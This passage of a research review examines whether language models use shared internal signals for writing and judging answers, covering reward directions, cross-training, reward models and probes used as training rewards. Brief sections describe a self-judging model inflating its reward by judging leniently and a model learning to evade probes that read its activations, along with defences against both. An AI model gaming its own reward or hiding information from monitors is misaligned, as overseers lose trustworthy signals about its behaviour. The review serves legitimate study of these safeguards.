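Removing the outcome direction gave a clearer result, with the model responding to the announcements almost as strongly as before. Li and colleagues measured how much the model's moves differed between good and bad announcements. The difference was 0.313 normally, 0.303 without the outcome direction, and 0.314 without a random direction.

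Removing it did change 8.2% of individual moves, while removing a random direction changed about 0.5%. This resembles the earlier example of a component that a network needs even though it carries no information about the particular case. The model seems to depend on something along this direction, but not much on the difference between good and bad news.

The result may not hold for every model. In Gemma-3-4B, a similar intervention reduced the difference from about 0.51 to 0.45, while intervening on a random direction left it at about 0.51. The researchers intervened only at the token where the model was choosing its move, so attention heads in later layers could still have read the announcement from earlier tokens and restored the missing information.

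The same pattern appears in choices between tasks. Gilg and colleagues found a preference direction that could almost completely control which task a model chose, but *Do bots feel bad?* points out that removing this direction left the model's natural choices essentially unchanged.

### What maze training changes

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B as Han and colleagues had and repeated the tests, this time removing the outcome direction at three layers at once. They also measured how well the direction predicted the reward still to come, beyond what the player's position, its progress and how surprising the last event was could predict.

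| Measure | Before maze training | After maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the announcement's effect when the direction is removed | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| Direction's share of the explained variation in future reward | 0.033 | 0.376 |

Both increases suggest that the direction took on a larger role with training. But its contribution to explaining the variation in future reward rose by only about 9 percentage points, and without the direction, the trained model still kept about four fifths of its response to announcements.

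The increases also depend on the details of training. The released code and the appendix of the original paper give different settings, and Li and colleagues tried both. The table shows the results with the code's settings. With the appendix's settings, which use smaller batches, the direction's share of the explained variation reached only 0.088. They trained each version only once, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

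These findings support part of the argument that training recruits an existing axis. A direction that could already influence the model became more closely connected to reward and more important for the model's choices. But before training, the direction contributed little to predicting future reward, and the model's response to announcements hardly depended on it, so it's doubtful that the direction already served as an estimate of how well the model was doing. Showing that a vector can steer an untrained model doesn't settle whether it serves as such an estimate, because steering along Li and colleagues' direction also worked before training.

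However, the comparison is indirect. Li and colleagues built their direction from the effects of the wind, while Han and colleagues built theirs from the model's own final moves, so the two directions may represent somewhat different things.

### Announced and unannounced outcomes

If a direction represents how good an outcome was, it should give the same reading no matter how the model received information about that outcome. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the model its score change immediately after the wind, whether or not there had been an announcement.

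The wording of the score made little difference. A direction built from scores written as numbers distinguished good from bad outcomes with an AUC of 0.670 in Qwen3-4B. On scores written as sentences, its AUC was 0.648. It therefore kept 87% of its advantage over chance:

(0.648 − 0.5) / (0.670 − 0.5) ≈ 0.87

The announcement mattered much more. A direction built from announced outcomes had an AUC of 0.830 on other announced outcomes but only 0.580 on unannounced ones, so it kept 24% of its advantage over chance. In both cases the model had just read the same score.

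A TD error would also depend on the announcement, but in the opposite way. Suppose the player expects zero points and there is no discount. An announcement of +15 produces a TD error of +15 when it arrives, and the wind then produces none. Without an announcement, the wind produces the full error. A direction that represented TD error should therefore separate good and bad outcomes more strongly after an unannounced wind than after an announced one. Instead, Li and colleagues found that announced outcomes were easier to distinguish.

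To find out where the information came from, the researchers edited transcripts from another version of the test, which reported where the player had landed but never stated the score change. When they swapped only the good and bad announcements, the average difference between the readings for good and bad outcomes slightly reversed. Swapping the reports of where the player had landed removed only 18% of the difference.

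This comparison isn't entirely even because the announcement names the tile, while the landing report gives only coordinates, which the model would have to look up on the board. The reading may therefore be strongest when the text states the outcome plainly. But this can't fully explain the dependence on announcements, which also appeared when the model had just read its score.

The readings before the wind fit an estimate of value somewhat better. With a discount of 5% per move, a reward of 15 is worth about 12.9 three moves before it arrives and 14.3 one move before, so the difference between good and bad readings should grow as the wind approaches. It grew in three of the four untrained models but shrank in Gemma-3-4B.

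Maze training made the outcome direction less dependent on the announcement, but afterwards the direction still kept only 40% of its advantage on unannounced outcomes. A reward direction that Li and colleagues extracted with Han and colleagues' method kept 22% before training and 75% afterwards. The original reward vectors may therefore come closer to measuring the outcome itself, at least in a model trained on the maze.

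This kind of dependence would be a serious weakness in a judge. If an earlier message calling an answer good or bad changed the answer's internal score, the score would partly reflect that message rather than the answer itself.

### Progress, feeling and whose goal it is

Some researchers connect these directions with valence, the quality that makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant. *Do bots feel bad?* reviews the evidence on whether language models have functional valence. This means having states with the same causes and effects as pleasure or displeasure, whether or not the model feels anything. The review finds that the evidence so far doesn't establish that language models have such states.

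One objection is that progress towards a goal and feeling good often occur separately. A calm chess player can follow how well a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure, and people often become anxious as they get closer to something they want. Pleasant states also tend to make animals seek more of whatever caused them, while unpleasant states tend to make animals avoid the cause. Backtracking and refusal don't clearly fit this pattern.

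Another objection is that the model doesn't need an internal representation of reward to learn during maze training, because the training program changes its weights directly. In animals, a pleasant or unpleasant experience can change future choices by updating how much the animal values an option. The review finds no evidence that the welfare axis updates the model's later choices within a conversation.

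The directions might also represent beliefs about feelings. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic researchers found directions for emotions such as fear and joy, but the model used the same ones for itself, for users and for fictional characters. A direction like this could help the model write about a frightened character without causing anything like fear in the model itself.

These objections matter less for whether writing and judging share a representation, because an estimate of progress would be a useful evaluation even if the model felt nothing. A more relevant criticism is that Han and colleagues extracted their vectors when the model reached a Gold or Mold tile. In their test on school mathematics, they measured the axis just after telling the model whether its answer was right. The axis could therefore register an outcome after it occurs instead of predicting it. But the axis also distinguished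 right from wrong answers to factual questions, which is some evidence that it can do more.

It's also unclear whose success the axis represents. The review suggests measuring the axis while the model only watches someone else attempt a task. If the axis tracks the other person's success, it could help a model judge answers from any source. If it responds only to the model's own attempts, it might still affect how the model writes and rates its own work, but a model comparing two other models' answers would need a different signal.

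## Training one ability and measuring the other

Training is another way to intervene on a model. If a model uses the same machinery to write answers and to judge them, training it on one task should change its performance on the other. Earlier experiments looked for the effects of training on internal signals. Training a preference for one word raised that word's score along the value axis, and maze training gave an outcome direction a larger role in the model's moves. The experiments below mostly measure the two abilities themselves. This method is less precise than ablation because training can change every weight, and the test scores don't show which changes mattered.

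### Harm in both directions

*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compared the two abilities in a setting where stored knowledge should matter little. Two models answered questions about a passage in the prompt, their only source of information, and then judged their own answers. On three benchmarks, SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA, the models wrote right answers more often than they judged their answers correctly. This pattern did not hold on the fourth, MuSiQue, where each question requires several steps.

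On those three benchmarks, the judges would have been right more often if they had approved every answer. Such a judge can still be useful for filtering answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then accepts 65 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are 73% accurate, but 84% of the answers it accepts are right, so keeping only those would raise accuracy from 80% to 84%.

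In other comparisons, whether models are better at producing or judging depends on the task. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often worse at checking solutions than at producing them in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. Sieker and Zarrieß, in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, found that many models are much better at judging whether language suits its context than at producing language that does.

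Bandyopadhyay attributes the weak judgments to the models paying little attention to the evidence. When judging, they attended to the passage three to five times less than when writing, and they barely attended to the answer they were judging. But attention weights don't establish what a verdict depends on. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, a model's stated confidence depended mainly on its activations at the line break after its answer, where an assessment seemed to have formed already. A model that bases its verdict on such an assessment could be using the answer even if it barely attends to the answer directly.

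Bandyopadhyay then fine-tuned the models on each task using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights W fixed and adds to them the product BA of two narrow trainable matrices. Models trained on writing accepted too many answers, while those trained on judging wrote worse ones.

### How shared weights can interfere

Harm in both directions might look like evidence that the two abilities are separate, but it suggests that they share at least some weights. Let L_W be the model's loss on writing and L_J its loss on judging. A small training step of size η that reduces L_W changes L_J by approximately

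ΔL_J ≈ −η ∇L_W · ∇L_J

The gradients ∇L_W and ∇L_J measure how the writing loss and the judging loss change with each weight. If the two tasks used entirely different weights, the dot product of the gradients would be zero, and training on one task would leave the other unchanged. Interference therefore requires weights that affect both tasks. For example, if ∇L_W is (2, 1) and ∇L_J is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, so a gradient descent step on the writing loss with a learning rate of 0.01 improves writing but raises the judging loss by about 0.01. However, the shared weights may only help the model read the passage or choose words, rather than assess the quality of an answer.

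A model that uses a single quality score for both writing and judging could still accept too many answers after training on writing. Suppose it favours the highest-scoring answer when writing and accepts any answer scoring above 1.2 when judging. At first, the right answer scores 1.5 and a plausible wrong one scores 1.0. Training raises these scores to 3.0 and 2.0. The model now favours the right answer more strongly when writing because the gap has widened, but it accepts both when judging because the threshold hasn't changed. Measuring how well its verdict probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones would distinguish an outdated threshold from a loss of information.

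Training can also change the form of a model's answers more than their content. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs. Scores on four benchmarks that require written answers fell by an average of 35 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, which were based on the probabilities of the answer options, changed by no more than three points. On one of the written benchmarks, the share of answers that the grading program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. A model trained to give short verdicts might likewise write worse answers mainly because it has learned to be terse.

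### Training a model only to judge

In mathematics, training models to judge answers has helped them write answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They rewarded one version of each model for solving problems and another only for judging its own answers correctly, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch. A third version alternated between the two tasks.

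The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy at judging solutions from a different model.

| Measure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving, after training to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Solving, after training to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Solving, after alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| Judging, before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
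| Judging, after training to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging, after training to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them. They also wrote shorter solutions, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, while learning to solve doesn't improve judging. The claim about learning to solve holds for the two smaller models, but in the largest, training to solve improved judging by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.0 from training to judge.

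If training to solve improved the models only a little, matching them by training to judge is also a modest achievement. In a separate test, the 1.5B model chose its answers by majority vote and scored 52.2% on MATH500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve, and 55.2% after training to judge.

Some of the transfer probably happened through written reasoning. The models could reason in text before giving a verdict, and the reward reinforced that text too. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often write their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging. A model that does this practises solving problems even when only its verdicts earn a reward. The transfer is therefore good evidence that the two tasks share problem-solving skills, but weaker evidence that they share an internal signal of correctness. Training the models to give verdicts without written reasoning would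 help distinguish these two explanations.

In a test closer to evaluation during writing, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions, then asked the models to continue them. The version trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the original model, while the version trained to solve improved only slightly. Training to judge seems to have made the model better at recovering from errors partway through a solution.

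The training schedule also mattered. The 7B model averaged 40.3% when training alternated between the two goals, but 37.2% when every step combined them. A poor result from mixed training may therefore be due to the schedule alone, as with the policy and value networks trained on video games.

### When the writer is also the judge

Other researchers have trained one model for both roles from the start. *V1* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B became better at programming when it learned both to write code and to compare pairs of solutions. Training the model longer on writing code alone didn't help, so extra training time doesn't explain the gain.

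A judge may also need to keep learning because the answers change. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares a verifier that learns alongside the generator with one whose weights stay fixed. The fixed verifier led to worse results on all five benchmarks, and its error rate rose as the generator improved. Since the verifier itself hadn't changed, the answers must have become harder for it to judge. This fits Lin and colleagues' conclusion that solving and judging are weakly correlated mainly because judges are sensitive to the particular answers they assess.

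If a model's own verdicts determine its reward, it can also raise its reward by judging more leniently, without writing better answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this failure in a model that uses the same parameters to write and to judge. To prevent it, the researchers kept training the judge on examples with known verdicts and on the writer's current output, combined several verdicts, and added a penalty against collapse. The failure resembles the over-acceptance that Bandyopadhyay observed, except that here each lenient verdict also affects what the model learns to write next.

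Training with a verifier can improve a generator's answers even when the verifier itself isn't updated. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a generator revised its answers using feedback from a verifier with frozen weights, and earned a reward if the final version was right. The generator's first attempts also improved, even with no verifier present. Gains from training with a verifier therefore don't by themselves imply that writing and judging share a representation.

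Researchers can also add a judge without changing the writer. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) does this for a model that fills in masked text instead of writing strictly from left to right. The judge uses the writer's frozen weights, plus an adapter and a small output head that together have about 1% as many parameters as the writer, so the two networks share nearly all their weights. But the adapter changes the activations, so the judge may still rely on features that the writer doesn't use.

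### When recognition and recall appear

Chen and colleagues trained their models in solving or judging. Davidson and colleagues taught theirs the invented facts only through plain statements, with ten wordings of each fact, and didn't train them in either skill.

Recall started later than recognition but usually caught up with more training, although a gap remained in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher accuracy. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed.

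A single memory could produce these patterns, as could two separate ones. Suppose a model stores a strength s for the link between a disease and each possible cure. When judging, it accepts any cure with a strength above 2. When writing, it chooses among 10,000 names with probabilities proportional to e^s. Names it hasn't learned have a strength of zero.

| Stage | Strength of the link | Chance of writing the name | Verdict on the name |
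|---|---|---|---|
| Early training | 3 | 0.2% | Accept |
| Late training | 12 | 94% | Accept |
| After training on unrelated facts | 6 | 4% | Accept |
| After an update: old name | 6 | 0.2% | Accept |
| After an update: new name | 12 | 94% | Accept |

In this toy model, recognition appears before recall and outlasts it. After an update, the model writes only the new name but still accepts both, because the names compete when it writes, whereas it judges each one separately. Real models may store facts quite differently, but the order in which the two abilities appear is still only weak evidence that they rely on separate knowledge.

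Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in much larger models whose training data is unknown. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for about half of the basketball games from around 2013. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones.

### Training the two scores to agree

A yes/no comparison misses cases where a model writes an answer reluctantly but endorses it strongly. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compared two continuous scores. The writing score uses the probability p that the model begins its reply with the answer's first token. The judging score uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when someone proposes the same answer:

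l_write = log(p / (1 − p))

l_judge = log(P(Yes) / P(No))

If p is 0.2, the writing score is −1.39. If the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1, the judging score is 2.20. Rodriguez and colleagues measured the correlation between the two scores across many questions and answers. In one example of disagreement, Gemma 2 2B's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

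They then trained models to rank answers the same way in both tasks. If a model was more likely to write one answer than another, training raised its probability of saying "Yes" to the first relative to the second:

L = −log σ(β[log P(Yes | first) − log P(Yes | second)])

σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to that difference. Across all models and tasks, the correlation rose by 0.318 on average.

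The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. Recall is the mean reciprocal rank of the right answers, scaled so that first place scores 100, second place 50 and tenth place 10.

| Task | Correlation before → after | Recall before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.764 → 0.942 | 19.4 → 22.1 |
| Finding a synonym | 0.584 → 0.766 | 17.9 → below 1 |
| Predicting the next word* | 0.061 → 0.600 | 79.0 → 52.9 |
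| Answering trivia questions* | 0.194 → 0.568 | 52.8 → 9.6 |

*Correlation among right answers only.

Training the model only on when to say "Yes" severely damaged its recall on trivia questions. The effect on recall was small in the Llama models for both trivia and next-word prediction, so the method doesn't always cause severe damage. Better agreement also didn't guarantee better verdicts, since the AUC of Gemma's judging score fell from 0.970 to 0.935 on the category task.

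The correlation also rose when the training and test examples had no words in common, from 0.759 to 0.933 on the category task. It rose among right answers alone (0.530 to 0.855) and among wrong answers alone (0.325 to 0.869), so the overall correlation wasn't just due to both scores separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model seems to have based its verdicts on much of the same information that influences what it writes. That information could be quite simple, such as how common a word is, rather than an assessment of the answer.

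Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the writing score to follow the judging score. This was less effective at making the two scores agree. For synonyms in Gemma 2 2B, the correlation fell from 0.584 to 0.471. But the reverse training more than doubled recall on the category task, from 19.4 to 43.1. They suggest that the writing probabilities may be better calibrated because language models originally learn to predict text.

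### Reward models made from language models

To turn a language model into a reward model, developers usually add a linear head, which converts the final activation vector h into a single number, r = u·h. They then train the network on pairs of answers so that the preferred one, y⁺, scores higher than the rejected one, y⁻:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an explicit reward model. A language model also defines an implicit reward through the probability it gives to an answer y to a question x:

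r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is usually the model before this training, and β is a fixed scale. An answer has a positive reward if training has made it more likely. DPO, the method used to train preferences for single words, adjusts this reward.

With an implicit reward, the same probabilities determine what the model writes and how it scores an answer. We might therefore expect a good judge of this kind to be a good writer as well. But the reward depends on how much a probability has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose training doubles the probability of the right answer from 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion, and halves that of a wrong answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. With β = 0.1, the rewards are

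right answer: 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069

wrong answer: 0.1 × log 0.5 = −0.069

The reward correctly favours the right answer, but the model is still 250,000 times more likely to write the wrong one.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank every right answer above every wrong one without becoming much better at writing right answers. One such model multiplies the original probability of every right answer by e^(δ/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling affects right and wrong answers equally, so each right answer's reward exceeds each wrong answer's by exactly δ. The total probability of writing a right answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, which makes little practical difference if the original probability was one in a billion.

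Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are thought to be much easier to check than to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer orderings of the points that form such a cycle over those that don't. On new networks, the implicit reward model chose correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit one. But the implicit model couldn't write a single correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on.

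To check a proposed cycle, a model only needs to detect a step between two unconnected points, but to write one it has to plan ahead to avoid dead ends. A network can therefore be much better at checking than at writing while using the same weights, and even the same output probabilities, for both, so the gap alone isn't evidence of separate mechanisms.

Razin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit ones tended to be less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but did about as well or better on unfamiliar mathematics and programming tasks. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the way training affects individual tokens. Raising the probability of one answer may not raise that of another answer with the same meaning but different words. An explicit model instead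 scores the activations, which can be similar for both answers. Two reward models that start from the same network can therefore base their judgments on different things, depending on which output scores the answers.

An earlier experiment tested whether preserving the ability to write helps a reward model judge. A new head starts with random weights, so training it can distort the features that the language model has already learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original text output alongside the reward head and trained both:

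L_total = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

The text loss L_text, weighted by α, trains the network to keep producing the preferred answers. The table shows how often versions of Gemma 2B agreed with preference labels after training on 400,000 pairs.

| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features frozen, new head only | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Reward training only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
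| Reward and text training | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Three ordinary reward models combined | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |

Keeping the text output helped most on HHH-Alignment, one of the two unfamiliar benchmarks. We would expect this if the features for writing were also useful for judging. But combining three ordinary reward models achieved part of the same gain, so the text loss may also help by reducing overfitting. The version that kept the original features frozen did worst on all three tests, so those features weren't enough on their own.

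### Internal features as a training reward

Researchers can also use a probe as the judge and train the model to write text that the probe scores highly. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B.

One probe locates factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are the main part of the reward. Prasad and colleagues trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, so the probes' standard of truth comes partly from outside the model. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared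 with $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

The complete system, which monitors the model as it writes and chooses the best of 32 proposed fixes, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting the fixes into the answer, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the fixes themselves. Only 10 came from a change in the model's ordinary writing. With monitoring and inserted fixes, the original model already made about 31% fewer false claims than it did without them.

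Those 10 points are the most relevant result here because the training rewarded the model for fixing flagged claims in a separate prompt, yet its first drafts also became more accurate. The average number of claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 before training to 63.4 after, so the model wasn't just making fewer claims. Its scores on standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Learning to reconsider claims therefore transferred to writing answers, although the training also involved writing because the model had to write the corrections.

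The probes also selected better fixes than the original model did when it rated them from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates for each claim, choosing by probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The activations contained useful information that the written ratings didn't reflect, though the probes had the advantage of training on Gemini's labels.

A probe used as a reward can stop being valid if the model learns to score well on it without improving. This can happen more easily when the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, because the model can then raise its score by changing its activations while writing much the same text. Prasad and colleagues instead ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could raise its score only by changing what it wrote.

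The reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues applied them to the trained model's own activations, the probes selected successful fixes about as often as when applied to the frozen copy's. However, this comparison used only one training run, and the training had not rewarded the model for hiding information from a probe on its own activations. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could make evasion more of a problem. The system that graded the final answers was also much the same as the one that had labelled the probes' training data.

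*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests a different safeguard, repeatedly refitting the probes as the model changes. Researchers aligned the model using only probe scores. With continual refitting, the model's behaviour improved, and a linear probe could still detect the target property in its activations afterwards. But a refitted probe can adjust to changes in the representation, so its success doesn't show that the model still represents the property along the same direction.
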